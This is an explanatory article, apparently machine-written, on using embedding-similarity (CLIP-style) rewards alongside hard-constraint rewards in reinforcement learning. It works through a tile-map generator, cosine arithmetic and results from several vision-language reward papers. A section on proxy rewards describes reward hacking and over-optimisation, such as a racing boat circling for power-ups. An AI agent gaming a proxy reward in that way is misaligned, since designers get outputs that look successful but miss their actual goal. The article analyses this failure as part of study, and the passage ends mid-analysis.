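# Embedding-similarity rewards and their conflict with hard constraints in reinforcement learning

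## Rewards, embeddings and constraints: the basic ideas

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to take actions that earn a high score, called the reward. Usually a programmer writes the reward as a formula. With an embedding-similarity reward, a neural network instead converts both the program's output and a description or example of the desired result into lists of numbers, and the reward is high when the two lists are close together. Such a reward can express goals that nobody can write as a formula, but it measures them only roughly. It is also often used alongside rewards for meeting exact conditions, which can favor different outputs.

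Suppose a program edits a small game map one tile at a time, and a designer asks it for twenty monsters in a map that looks as if a person had designed it. A line of code can count the monsters, but no comparable line can check for the look of human design, even though most players would recognise it. *Human-Aligned Procedural Level Generation Reinforcement Learning via Text-Level-Sketch Shared Representation* (Baek, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for requests of this kind. The system uses a similarity reward because style is hard to capture in a handwritten one. Its map is a grid of 16 by 16 cells, and each cell is empty, a wall or a bat, which is the monster in this game.

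### The map editor as a reinforcement-learning problem

*PCGRL* (Khalifa, Bontrager and colleagues, 2020) introduced this way of making game levels. The generator starts from random tiles and makes one small change at a time, and the system scores each change by how much closer it brings the level to the goal.

The agent is the program that makes the changes. The state is its situation at a given moment, here the current map and the agent's position on it. In Baek and colleagues' version, the agent has seven possible actions. It can step up, down, left or right, or turn the tile it stands on into an empty cell, a wall or a bat. The policy is the rule that picks an action in each state, often by assigning probabilities to the actions, and training adjusts this rule. After every action the agent receives a reward, which is a single number. An episode is one run from the random map to the finished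 one, and here it lasts up to 1,500 steps.

The agent's aim is a high return, the sum of the rewards still to come, with later rewards counting for less:

$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \cdots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example with $\gamma = 0.99$, where a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 now if it is 15 steps away and 0.84 if it is 17 steps away. Baek and colleagues also set $\gamma$ to 0.99. At this value, a reward of 1 that is 100 steps away is worth about 0.37, and one at the end of a 1,500-step episode is worth less than a millionth at the start. This is one reason to reward the agent after each edit instead of only for the finished map.

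The designer has made two requests, one about the monster count and one about the human look, but the agent receives a single number as its reward at each step. Most of the difficulty starts with deciding how to represent both requests in that number.

### Embeddings and contrastive training

Comparing two maps cell by cell is a poor test of style. If every wall moves one cell to the right, many cells change, but the map looks much the same to a person. Embeddings are a way around this problem. An embedding is a vector, or fixed-length list of numbers, that a trained network called an encoder assigns to a text, an image or a state, so that similar inputs get nearby vectors. Baek and colleagues' encoder gives each map a vector of 64 numbers. The information is in where a map's vector lies relative to the vectors of other maps, and none of the 64 numbers has a label such as "symmetry" or "crowding".

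What counts as similar depends on how the encoder was trained, and the usual method is contrastive training. The best-known example is CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), a vision-language model, meaning one that learns from images and text together. Radford, Kim and colleagues at OpenAI trained it on 400 million images and their accompanying texts from the internet (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). CLIP has one encoder for images and another for text, and both produce vectors in the same space, so a picture and a sentence can be compared directly.

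The encoders are trained on batches of $N$ images and their $N$ texts. For each batch, they compute the similarity of every image to every text, which fills an $N \times N$ table. The textbook *Generative Models* (2026) puts the true pairs on the diagonal, so every other entry is a mismatch. Each training step changes the encoders to raise the diagonal entries and lower the others. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, so each step compared 32,768 correct pairings with more than a billion wrong ones. Nobody has to label the images, because the only supervision is which text came with which image.

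The quantity that training reduces is a version of the InfoNCE loss, which comes from van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*. It treats the task as a multiple-choice question: out of $N$ candidates, which one is the true match? In the form with a temperature, which *Diverse Text-to-Image Generation via Contrastive Noise Optimization* (2025) also uses, the loss for one image is

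$$L = -\log \frac{\exp(s_{+}/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} \exp(s_j/\tau)}$$

Here $s_{+}$ is the image's similarity to its own text, the $s_j$ are its similarities to all the texts in the batch (including its own), and $\tau$ is the temperature, which controls how much small differences matter. The fraction is the probability that the model assigns to the right text. For example, if the right text has a similarity of 0.30 and two others have 0.20 and 0.10, then at $\tau = 1$ the right text gets a probability of 0.37, barely above the 0.33 of a random guess. At $\tau = 0.07$, CLIP's starting value in training, it gets 0.77. CLIP computes the loss from image to text and from text to image, and averages the two.

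The loss depends only on the differences between similarities, so adding 0.2 to all three numbers in the example would not change it. A similarity of 0.30 therefore has no fixed meaning such as "30 percent of the way there", and a designer who wants to use similarity as a reward has to find out what range it covers in practice.

Contrastive training teaches an encoder to keep whatever helps distinguish the right match from the wrong ones, and does little to preserve anything else. A caption such as "a cave full of bats" fits a map with nineteen bats as well as one with twenty-one. Van den Oord and colleagues say their method is meant to keep the information that different parts of a signal share and discard more local detail. They also note that networks trained to classify images can lack "the ability to count", since classification does not need it. Embeddings therefore suit requests about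 style but are less promising for requests that specify an exact number of something.

### Cosine similarity

The similarity in these formulas is normally cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. To compute it, multiply the vectors entry by entry, add up the products (this sum is the dot product), and divide by the two lengths:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\| \, \|v\|}$$

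With two-dimensional vectors the whole calculation fits on a line. Let the embedding of a human-designed map be $v = (4, 3)$. Its length is $\sqrt{16 + 9} = 5$. Let the agent's map have the embedding $u = (3, 4)$, also of length 5. The dot product is $3 \cdot 4 + 4 \cdot 3 = 24$, and the cosine is $24/25 = 0.96$, which corresponds to an angle of about 16 degrees. Other positions for the agent's map give other values:

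| Agent's map $u$ | Dot product with (4, 3) | Length of $u$ | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 24 | 5 | 0.96 |
| (8, 6) | 50 | 10 | 1 |
| (−3, 4) | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| (−4, −3) | −25 | 5 | −1 |

The vector (8, 6) is twice as long as the target but has the maximum cosine similarity of 1, because the measure depends only on direction. CLIP therefore first scales every embedding to length 1, after which the dot product of two embeddings equals their cosine similarity.

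A similarity reward is computed from how close the agent's state or output is to a target in an embedding space. The reference is the text, image or example whose embedding serves as the target. *Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues, 2023) uses text as the reference. It rewards a simulated humanoid robot with the cosine similarity between CLIP's embedding of the robot's current image and its embedding of a phrase such as "a humanoid robot kneeling". For the map editor, the reference is a human-designed level.

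### Proxy rewards

A similarity reward is a proxy reward, which training optimises in place of the designer's actual goal. The designer wants a map that looks human-made, but the agent earns reward for high cosine similarity to one particular human-made map. The proxy is useful because the two often go together, but training responds only to the reward.

Reward hacking means scoring well on a proxy by exploiting its errors while doing badly on the true goal. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) cite a boat in a racing game that circled to collect power-ups instead of following the course. They also give the example of a cleaning robot whose owner values each of three clean rooms at 1, but whose reward counts only the attic. A robot that cleans only the attic scores 1, while one that cleans the bedroom and the kitchen scores 0, although the owner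 would value its work at 2. Training on this reward will favour the worse robot.

Over-optimisation is the same problem seen over the course of training. It means optimising a proxy past the point where the true goal stops improving or gets worse. In Skalse and colleagues' illustration, both rewards rise at first, then the true reward falls while the proxy keeps rising. The map editor might follow this pattern. Its first edits turn random noise into rooms and corridors, which probably raises the cosine similarity and also looks better to a person. Later edits might find odd tile patterns that the encoder happens to place near human maps but that no person would draw. Someone watching only the reward curve would see steady progress throughout.

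*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey of reinforcement learning for language models, points out that each reward term added to guide the agent is also something new for it to exploit. But leaving terms out can cause problems too. If the request is for twenty monsters, a map with only three could still earn a high similarity reward for its convincing human style, so the training has to account for the requested number somehow.

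### Hard constraints and constraint rewards

A hard constraint is a condition that every acceptable output must meet, however good the output is otherwise. If twenty monsters is a hard constraint, a map with nineteen is out, and its style does not come into the decision. In symbols, with $m(s)$ for the number of monsters in the finished map $s$, the problem is

$$\text{maximise } \text{similarity}(s) \quad \text{subject to } m(s) = 20$$

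The condition applies to the finished map. The random starting map will almost always violate it, and the agent has to pass through many unacceptable maps before it reaches an acceptable one.

This creates a practical difficulty. If the agent received a reward only on reaching exactly twenty, it could go through long stretches of training with no sign of whether it was getting warmer. Designers therefore tend to use a constraint reward, which pays for reducing the measured distance to the required value. Baek and colleagues' version, with twenty as the target, is

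$$r_t = |20 - m_{t-1}| - |20 - m_t|$$

where $m_t$ is the number of monsters after step $t$. On a map with 26 bats, removing one earns $6 - 5 = 1$, adding one costs 1, and moving a wall earns nothing. Leaving discounting aside, an episode that begins with 26 bats and ends with 20 earns 6 in total, whatever detours the agent took, because the intermediate terms cancel. An episode that ends with 21 earns 5. The agent now has guidance at every edit, and in exchange a near miss has become almost as good as a hit.

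On its own that might do little harm, since 6 is still more than 5. Things change once the constraint reward stands in a sum with another reward. Suppose that the finished map's total score is $w \cdot \text{cosine} - |20 - m|$, where the weighting coefficient $w$ multiplies the similarity before the addition, and compare two maps:

| | Map A | Map B |
|---|---|---|
| Monsters | 20 | 17 |
| Cosine with the reference | 0.70 | 0.85 |
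| Total at $w = 10$ | 7.0 | 5.5 |
| Total at $w = 30$ | 21.0 | 22.5 |

At $w = 10$, the map with the right number of monsters scores higher. At $w = 30$, map B scores higher despite its three missing monsters, because its better style outweighs the penalty for them. The ranking switches at $w = 20$, where 0.05 of cosine is worth one monster. A hard constraint would reject map B at every value of $w$. Adding the condition to the sum instead lets style be traded against it, whatever the coefficient, which only sets the rate of exchange.

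A cosine can rise by at most 2, from −1 to 1, so if the similarity weight $w$ is below 0.5, no gain in style can make up for even one missing monster. However, the similarity reward is then very small relative to the count term and may have little effect on style.

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) argue in *Position* against enforcing non-negotiable requirements through a weighted sum with fixed coefficients. A constrained problem states the required level, so anyone can check whether the result meets it. A weighted sum replaces that level with a coefficient, and changing the coefficient to relax the requirement can pass for routine tuning. Their critique applies to sums that include the constrained quantity itself, such as the raw number of monsters. They exempt classical penalty methods, which penalise the violation, as the distance $|20 - m|$ does. The exemption is consistent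 with the arithmetic above, where a small enough $w$ protects the count, but a designer who picks $w = 30$ because the maps look nicer loses that protection.

Ramirez and colleagues also accept that a weighted sum can be the better tool when a quantity is only a preference. Whether "twenty monsters" is a preference depends on the game. If the designer would gladly accept eighteen in a handsome map, the sum describes what the designer wants, and the remaining question is how to weight monster count against appearance. But a score that ranks map B first is wrong if a later quest breaks unless there are exactly twenty monsters to defeat.

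## How similarity in an embedding space is turned into a reward

The cosine in the scoring formula for the two maps can compare different kinds of embeddings. The agent's vector can represent a single picture, a whole video, or the change since the episode began, and the reference can be a sentence, a photograph, or a finished map. Researchers have tried many of these combinations, mostly on simulated robots, and the choice affects what the agent learns.

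### The main constructions

The simplest reward is the one that Rocamonde and colleagues use with CLIP, the cosine between the current image and a sentence:

$$r_t = \cos\big(f(o_t),\, h(l)\big)$$

Here $o_t$ is an image of the state at step $t$, $l$ is the task description, $f$ is the image encoder and $h$ is the text encoder. The description never changes during training, so the system embeds it once. It then embeds the images in batches and passes the rewards to a standard learning algorithm, which needs no other modification.

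A still image carries little information about movement. A half-open drawer looks the same whether a robot is opening it or closing it. Sontakke, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *RoboCLIP*, therefore embed a video of the whole episode. Their encoder, S3D, learned from short clips of people doing everyday activities, paired with descriptions. The system records 128 frames, keeps 32 of them, and pays the agent only at the last step $T$:

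$$r_t = \begin{cases} 0 & t < T \\ z_{\text{text}} \cdot z_{\text{video}} & t = T \end{cases}$$

This is a dot product that is not divided by the vectors' lengths, so a longer video vector can raise the reward even if it is no better aligned. The agent also gets no guidance during the episode. Even so, on three simulated robot-arm tasks (closing a drawer, closing a door and pressing a button), agents trained on the text reward earned more than twice the true task reward of agents trained with two standard imitation methods. However, Sontakke and colleagues picked the best version of each agent by its true task reward, which a designer who needs a similarity reward usually does not have. When they replaced the video encoder with CLIP and gave it only the last image, the reward was useless.

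A third construction keeps still images but subtracts the starting point. It comes from Cui, Niekum and colleagues (2022), in *Can Foundation Models Perform Zero-Shot Task Specification For Robot Manipulation?*, who call their framework ZeST. They take the cosine between the change in the agent's image embedding and the desired change in the reference. Subtraction should remove much of what stays constant, such as the kitchen around the microwave. Adeniji, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Language Reward Modulation for Pretraining Reinforcement Learning*, use a dot product instead:

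$$r_t = \big(f(o_t) - f(o_0)\big) \cdot \big(h(l) - h(l_0)\big)$$

If $l$ is "open microwave", then $l_0$ is the opposite instruction, "close microwave". The dot product gives a larger reward for a larger change in the right direction.

Adeniji and colleagues used language rewards only for pretraining, with many different instructions, and then trained the robot on a handwritten reward. They did this because three language rewards they plotted over an expert's successful episodes, including ZeST, were very noisy and did not rise smoothly towards the end. Their main pretraining reward came from R3M, a network trained to score how well a text explains the change between two video frames. In one comparison, on picking up a cup, they used ZeST instead, and it did reasonably well.

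In another test on the same task, they replaced the instructions with snippets of Shakespeare. Without a separate bonus for novelty, the snippets worked about as well as relevant instructions, but with the bonus, relevant instructions were clearly better. At least some of the benefit of pretraining therefore seems to have had little to do with what the text meant.

None of these formulas requires a text. Cui and colleagues compared several kinds of reference in a simulated kitchen. For each one, they ranked recorded images of the robot by similarity and checked how many of the top 25 showed the goal achieved. These are the results with CLIP:

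| Reference | Top 25 images that met the goal |
|---|---|
| Images from the same kitchen | 90.8% |
| Images from the internet | 60.7% |
| Drawings | 41.9% |
| Text | 9.8% |
| Random choice, for comparison | 11.4% |

Text did no better than chance. This result may slightly understate how well text can work, since on another measure it worked better with straight-line distance than with cosine similarity. But same-scene images did much better than text, which favours using an example image whenever a designer has one.

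Rewarding similarity to an example can also reward features of the example that nobody asked for. In one of Sontakke and colleagues' demonstrations, the arm twirled its wrist while opening a hinged cabinet. The trained robot copied the twirl, missed the handle, and opened the cabinet by pushing near the hinge. The map designer wants some of this copying, to get the style of a human-made level, but the reference level may not have twenty monsters.

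All of these rewards pay for partial resemblance. Baumli, Baveja and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*, instead turn similarity into a yes-or-no decision. They compare the image with the right description and with descriptions of other tasks, and convert the similarities into a probability:

$$p_t = \frac{\exp(f(o_t) \cdot h(l)/\tau)}{\sum_{l'} \exp(f(o_t) \cdot h(l')/\tau)}, \qquad r_t = \begin{cases} 1 & p_t > \beta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

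This is the same multiple-choice calculation as in CLIP's training, with a threshold $\beta$ added. In the earlier example, where the right text got a probability of 0.77, the agent would earn the reward at $\beta = 0.7$ but not at $\beta = 0.8$. Comparing against alternatives gives the cosine a scale, but it also makes the reward depend on which alternatives are in the list. "A cave full of bats" is probably easy to tell from "an empty cave" and much harder to tell from "a cave with nineteen bats".

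Baumli and colleagues tested this reward in a simulated house, where agents had to find, lift and place objects, and on an emulated Android phone, where they had to open apps. The true score rose together with the similarity reward, though it stayed somewhat lower, and the researchers saw no reward hacking within their training budget. On the phone, descriptions of the finished state, such as "Screenshot of [TASK] on Android", worked better than commands beginning with "Open". The researchers suspect this is because CLIP learned from captions, which describe pictures.

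### The strongest early case: a kneeling robot

Rocamonde and colleagues made the best early case for using plain cosine similarity as the reward. They trained agents without demonstrations, without fine-tuning CLIP and, for their main tasks, without a true reward. They also proposed an optional correction called goal-baseline regularisation.

The correction addresses the fact that a cosine responds to everything in an image, including the background. The designer writes a second text, the baseline, which describes the scene without the goal. If the goal is "a humanoid robot kneeling", the baseline is "a humanoid robot". Let $s$, $g$ and $b$ be the embeddings of the image, the goal and the baseline, all scaled to length 1, and let $L$ be the straight line through $b$ and $g$. The reward is

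$$R = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big\|\,\alpha\,\text{proj}_L s + (1-\alpha)\,s - g\,\big\|^2$$

where $\text{proj}_L s$ is the point on the line closest to $s$, and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets the strength. At $\alpha = 0$ the formula reduces to the ordinary cosine, because the squared distance between two vectors of length 1 is $2 - 2\,s \cdot g$. At $\alpha = 1$ only the position along the line counts, and the reward ignores every difference at right angles to it.

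A made-up example shows the effect. Let the goal be $g = (0.8, 0.6, 0)$ and the baseline be $b = (0.8, -0.6, 0)$, so only the second number distinguishes kneeling from not kneeling. Suppose the third number reflects the background. Image P, of a robot kneeling in a strange room, has the embedding $(0.48, 0.6, 0.64)$. Image Q, of a robot half-kneeling against a plain background, has the embedding $(0.96, 0.28, 0)$.

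| Strength | Reward for P (kneeling, strange room) | Reward for Q (half kneeling, plain room) |
|---|---|---|
| $\alpha = 0$ | 0.744 | 0.936 |
| $\alpha = 0.5$ | 0.936 | 0.946 |
| $\alpha = 1$ | 1.000 | 0.949 |

The plain cosine scores the wrong image much higher, and full projection reverses the order. In a real embedding space, however, the line between two short texts may leave out something that matters for the task. Rocamonde and colleagues therefore tuned $\alpha$ and found that most intermediate values worked better than either extreme.

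They started with two classic control problems with known true rewards. In CartPole, the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright. CLIP's reward, plotted against the pole's angle, peaked when the pole was vertical, and regularisation made little difference. In MountainCar, a car has to reach the top of a hill. The reward peaked in roughly the right place, but the rest of the curve was so irregular that training on it failed. The standard version of the game is a bare line drawing. After the researchers added realistic textures to the mountain and the car and applied regularisation, the reward curve resembled the slope of the hill, and agents solved the task every time at most values of $\alpha$, as they did in CartPole.

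Rocamonde and colleagues removed the standard CartPole rule that ends an episode when the pole falls, which makes their result more convincing. Under that rule, any positive reward would teach an agent to balance the pole, because longer episodes collect more reward.

The main experiment used a simulated humanoid robot and eight poses, each described in one sentence, with no regularisation. A human rater watched 100 episodes per pose and counted an episode as a success if the robot held the pose for at least half of it. The success rate was 100% for five poses: kneeling, sitting in the lotus position, standing up, raising both arms and doing the splits. It was 64% for hands on hips and 0% for both standing on one leg and crossing the arms. Success on the lotus position is a real achievement for a reward made from one sentence, because nobody had a formula for that pose. However, the rater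 was one of the authors, and the half-episode criterion is lenient.

As in MountainCar, appearance mattered a great deal. Kneeling succeeded in 36% of episodes with the simulator's original colours and camera. More realistic textures raised this to 91%, and a better camera angle raised it to 100%, with no change to the physics or the task. A tile map of walls and bats looks much less like a photograph than a humanoid robot does, which is a reason to train an encoder on maps, as Baek and colleagues do, instead of using CLIP unmodified.

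### Would larger models remove the failures?

Rocamonde and colleagues attribute most of the failures to the limits of the CLIP models of the time, and expect larger models to overcome most of them. Their evidence is a comparison of four models on the kneeling task. The three smaller models, up to ViT-H-14, each gave a success rate of 0%, while the largest public CLIP model, ViT-bigG-14, gave 100%.

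They also measured how well each model's reward agreed with human labels of which images showed a kneeling robot. For this they used the EPIC distance, which compares two reward functions without training an agent. For tasks of this kind it is

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the reward and the labels. Perfect agreement gives 0, and no correlation gives about 0.71. The distance shrank steadily with model size, almost in a straight line on a logarithmic scale.

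Baumli and colleagues found a similar trend in different environments. As they increased the model from 200 million to 1.4 billion parameters, the reward became more accurate and the agents trained on it did better. Larger models therefore probably help, but the evidence that they will remove the failures is weaker. The success rates come from one pose and two training runs per model, and they jumped from 0% to 100% between the two largest models while the EPIC distance improved gradually. This makes it hard to predict from a steady trend in agreement when a given task will become learnable.

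Repeating the failed poses with a larger model of the same type would test the claim. Crossed arms and hands on hips are good candidates because Rocamonde and colleagues think CLIP failed on them by not distinguishing them well enough from ordinary standing, which looks similar. If a much larger model still gave them nearly the same reward as standing, that would be strong evidence against the claim. Standing on one leg is a poor test because the simulated robot has round feet and may be physically unable to do it. Goal-baseline regularisation did not fix the failure on any of the three poses, and higher strengths made the results worse.

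There is also reason to doubt that more of the same training would be enough. *FoMo rewards* (Lubana, Brehmer and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier findings that CLIP-style training produces something close to a "bag-of-words" model. Such a model recognises a person and a hat but not that the person is wearing the hat, and it gives "do A then B" almost the same embedding as "do B then A". If a model can mostly solve the training task without learning such relations, training puts little pressure on a larger model to learn them. This argument is about the training objective, and Lubana and colleagues did not test it across model sizes. Evidence that very large contrastive models reliably represent order and relations would rebut it.

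Other failures may be fixable without a larger model. Koussios, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning* that CLIP rewards often contain useful information but violate simple regularities of the task. For example, a pole leaning 15 degrees to the left should earn the same reward as one leaning 15 degrees to the right. They fine-tuned a small CLIP model during training to make its rewards follow such regularities, without using the true reward at that stage. The EPIC distance to the true reward fell in all four of their environments, from 0.43 to 0.28 in CartPole but only from 0.34 to 0.31 in a robot-arm reaching task.

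This evidence is weaker than it might appear, because Koussios and colleagues first trained the model on the true reward until it could partly solve each task. They report that the method cannot help a model that cannot interpret the scene at all, and that small models can fail where larger ones from the same family succeed. Their results suggest that model size and fine-tuning can partly substitute for each other.

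Some problems would remain however much the model improved. Rocamonde and colleagues note that a reward will be wrong if the text leaves out part of what the designer wants, and that this gets more likely as tasks become more complex. For example, the text "a cave that looks human-made" would give even a perfect encoder no information about the twenty monsters.

### What newer systems use

By 2026, much of the work on visual rewards had moved from CLIP to generative vision-language models, which take images and text as input and output text. A common method is to show the model two images from the agent's experience and ask which is closer to the goal. A smaller reward network is then trained on the answers, so the large model does not have to evaluate every step.

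In *VLM-AR3L*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared this approach with CLIP on ten tasks. For each task, they made 100 pairs of images and checked how often each model picked the better image. Gemini 2.0 Flash, already an old model by then, was right in 70% to 91% of pairs, depending on the task. CLIP was right in 7% to 67%, where guessing would give 50%. CLIP did worst on opening a drawer, where it picked the worse image in almost every pair.

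They then trained agents. The table gives success rates for some of the tasks, with each method's best saved version of the agent:

| Task | CLIP cosine | VLM-AR3L |
|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | 100% | 100% |
| Straighten Rope | 100% | 100% |
| Drawer Open | 33% | 100% |
| Pass Water | 0% | 100% |
| Milk Cow (Minecraft) | 37% | 95% |
| Hunt Cow (Minecraft) | 2% | 52% |

The cosine reward did worse overall, but the agent trained on it solved the rope task completely. CLIP had picked the better rope image only 54% of the time, so accuracy on image pairs does not fully predict what an agent can learn. The comparison also does not settle the argument about scale, because the CLIP model in the labelling test, a ViT-L/14, was much smaller than the one Rocamonde and colleagues needed for kneeling.

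*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) describes an earlier comparison with a similar result. Rewards learned from AI preferences worked better than embedding similarity, rewards written as code and direct questions to a language model, but they were still noisy and sometimes encouraged unwanted behaviour.

Another option is to train a model specifically to score robots. *RoboReward* (2026) introduces an 8-billion-parameter model that was the most accurate of 22 models on a test with real robot recordings, ahead of much larger general-purpose ones. The general-purpose models' accuracy varied widely between robots and scenes. Targeted training data made up for a large difference in size, which is some evidence against relying on scale alone, even with generative models.

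For conditions that a program can check, *Code as Reward* (Venuto, Islam and colleagues, 2024) uses a vision-language model to write the program. The method accepts a program only if it reports success on two expert episodes and rarely does so on 100 random ones. For a condition like "twenty monsters", this is clearly a better fit than any similarity score.

A reward can also be computed from distances in the latent space of a world model. A world model is a network that predicts what will follow from an action, and its latent space is the space of its internal vectors. The reference is typically an image of the goal, and the system can measure how far both the current state and predicted states are from it. Like the cosine reward, this rewards closeness between embeddings, but the embeddings are learned from how the environment behaves instead of from captions.

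*DriveVLM-RL* (2026), on autonomous driving, still presents the raw CLIP cosine as the technical foundation for using vision-language models as rewards. In robotics, though, recent papers tend to treat it as a baseline to beat or a signal to correct. *MARVL* (2026) shows that the similarity reward fluctuates wildly even along an ideal trajectory, so it fine-tunes the encoder and projects onto a task direction, much as goal-baseline regularisation does. Chen and colleagues describe cosine scores as highly sensitive to how the goal is phrased, and *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) examines the same kind of fragility in vision-language reward models.

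The plain CLIP score has held up best in image generation. *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026) describes a shift towards larger vision-language models there too, but CLIP rewards still produce gains. In *SUDER* (2025), training an image generator on CLIP scores improved it substantially, almost as much as the paper's own method did.

*Reinforcement Learning Meets Masked Generative Models* (2025) reports that training on CLIP scores improved counting, despite CLIP's known weakness at it. The proposed explanation is that the training method compares images within a group, so CLIP's scores only have to rank them correctly. In a check on ten counting prompts, CLIP consistently gave higher scores when the number in the text matched the image, so its embeddings do retain some information about number. Ten prompts are a small sample, though, and do not establish that CLIP could tell a map with twenty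 bats from one with nineteen.

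## Why a linear and a non-linear reward pull apart

A designer who does not trust an embedding to tell twenty bats from nineteen can use a formula for the counting and the embedding only for style. Baek and colleagues do this by adding a constraint reward and a similarity reward after every edit. They found that a larger similarity reward made the maps meet their conditions slightly less well. They attribute this to one reward being linear and the other non-linear, an explanation that the arithmetic only partly supports.

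### What the agent earns over an episode

Let $v_t$ be the measured quantity after step $t$, such as the number of monsters, and let $c_t$ be the cosine similarity between the map and the reference. The constraint reward is the one given earlier, with any goal in place of twenty, and the similarity reward has the same form:

$$r_t^{\text{con}} = |\text{goal} - v_{t-1}| - |\text{goal} - v_t|, \qquad r_t^{\text{sim}} = c_t - c_{t-1}$$

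The first formula, which gives the agent a reward of $r_t^{\text{con}} + w\, r_t^{\text{sim}}$ with weighting coefficient $w$, is older than Baek and colleagues' system. *IPCGRL* (2025), which describes an earlier text-guided map editor, also uses it.

It helps to give each map a single score:

$$S_t = -|\text{goal} - v_t| + w\, c_t$$

The combined reward at step $t$ is then $S_t - S_{t-1}$. Without discounting, the intermediate scores cancel, as they did for the constraint reward alone, and the rewards of an episode with $T$ steps add up to $S_T - S_0$. The agent cannot change the starting map, so it maximizes its total reward by finishing on the map with the highest score. The same score ranked maps A and B earlier.

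Discounting stops the terms from cancelling completely. The score $S_t$ enters with weight $\gamma^{t-1}$ at step $t$ and leaves with weight $\gamma^t$ at the next step, so a part of size $(1-\gamma)\gamma^{t-1}$ remains:

$$G = -S_0 + (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=1}^{T-1} \gamma^{t-1} S_t + \gamma^{T-1} S_T$$

The weights on $S_1$ to $S_T$ add up to 1, so the return is a weighted average of the map's scores during the episode, minus the starting score. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and 1,500 steps, the first 69 maps carry half of the weight and the final map carries almost none. The agent is still rewarded for reaching a high-scoring map, but it earns a higher return by reaching one early and keeping it.

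These weights apply to the whole score, so discounting does not favour one reward over the other, and the best map to stay on is the same as before. But discounting can make a better map not worth reaching. Suppose that early in a long episode the agent has a map that scores 10. It could spend 50 steps rebuilding it into a map that scores 12, with an average score of 6 during those steps. Without discounting, this is a gain of 2. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the 50 rebuilding steps carry about 40% of the remaining weight, so the weighted average is 9.6 and the agent does better by leaving the map alone. This probably matters most for conditions that need a lot of rebuilding, such as a long winding path.

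At every step, Baek and colleagues' system draws a new reference from the human-made maps for the same instruction. Both cosines in a reward use the same reference, but the next reward uses another, so the terms cancel only on average. The agent therefore earns, on average, its mean cosine with all the human maps for that instruction. This equals its cosine with their average direction, multiplied by a factor of at most 1. The factor shrinks as the human maps become more varied, so greater variety acts like a smaller weight.

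### What is linear and what is not

A quantity is linear in another if equal changes in one always produce equal changes in the other. The constraint score $-|\text{goal} - v|$ is linear in the size of the error. Going from ten monsters too many to nine raises the score by 1, and so does going from one too many to none. Removing another monster then lowers the score by 1, so the score plotted against $v$ is two straight lines that meet in a corner at the goal. Neither line flattens as $v$ approaches the goal.

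Unlike a linear reward, a cosine reward has a slope that changes with the angle $\theta$ between the two embeddings. The slope of $\cos\theta$ is $-\sin\theta$, which is zero at a perfect match and grows in magnitude as the angle increases to 90 degrees. Increasing the angle from 0 to 0.1 radian (about 6 degrees) lowers the cosine by 0.005, while increasing it from 0.5 to 0.6 radian lowers the cosine by 0.052, about ten times as much.

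The slope falls again beyond 90 degrees and reaches zero when the vectors point in opposite directions. *The Hidden Pitfalls of the Cosine Similarity Loss* (2024) examines whether this second flat region hinders encoder training and concludes that its effect is negligible. The region could matter more for an agent that starts from a random map, if the encoder places such maps far from human ones.

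The cosine also changes more slowly when the agent's vector is longer. *On the Importance of Embedding Norms in Self-Supervised Learning* (2025) gives the size of the cosine's gradient as $\sin\theta$ divided by that vector's length. With the earlier reference (4, 3) and an agent's map at (3, 4), the cosine is 0.96. Shifting the map's vector by 0.1 towards the reference, at right angles to its current direction, raises the cosine by about 0.0054. If the map's vector is instead (6, 8), which points the same way but is twice as long, the same shift raises the cosine by only about 0.0027.

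These slopes determine how the agent trades one reward against the other. The weight $w$ fixes how much cosine makes up for losing one monster, about 0.033 at $w = 30$. But the agent edits tiles, and the amount of cosine it gains by giving up one monster depends on the current map. Near the reference it gains almost nothing, while further away the gain may be worth several monsters. A weight chosen by looking at one kind of map therefore produces a different trade-off on other kinds.

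The encoder is another source of non-linearity. It is a neural network, so equal changes to the tiles need not move the embedding by equal amounts. Rocamonde and colleagues' irregular reward curve for the untextured MountainCar shows how uneven the result can be. The quantity the constraint measures may also be non-linear in the tiles. Removing one bat always lowers the bat count by 1, but removing one wall can open a shortcut and cut the longest path by 28 steps, from 40 to 12, while removing the next wall may change nothing.

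Baek and colleagues measure path length by searching outwards from several randomly chosen empty cells and keeping the longest route found. This length can jump from one edit to the next, so the constraint reward for path length is linear in the measured length but not in the edits. Of their tasks, the ones that count walls or bats come closest to being linear in the edits.

### A constructed example with twenty monsters

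The following numbers are invented to show the mechanism, except for the factor of 30, which Baek and colleagues use to bring the two rewards to a similar size. The goal is 20 monsters, but the human reference maps have 14. Each monster above 14 turns the map's embedding 0.1 radian further away from the references, and nothing else about the map matters. With $w = 30\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the number the designer adjusts, a map with $m$ monsters scores

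$$S(m) = -|20 - m| + 30\lambda \cos\big(0.1\,(m - 14)\big)$$

At 20 monsters the angle is 0.6 radian. If the count could vary continuously, lowering it slightly would reduce the linear reward by 1 per monster and raise the similarity reward by $30\lambda \times 0.1 \times \sin(0.6) = 1.69\lambda$ per monster. If $\lambda$ is below 0.59, the gain is smaller than the loss and the best count is exactly 20. At $\lambda = 1$ the gain is larger at 20 monsters, so the best count drops to about 17.4, where the gain and loss are equal.

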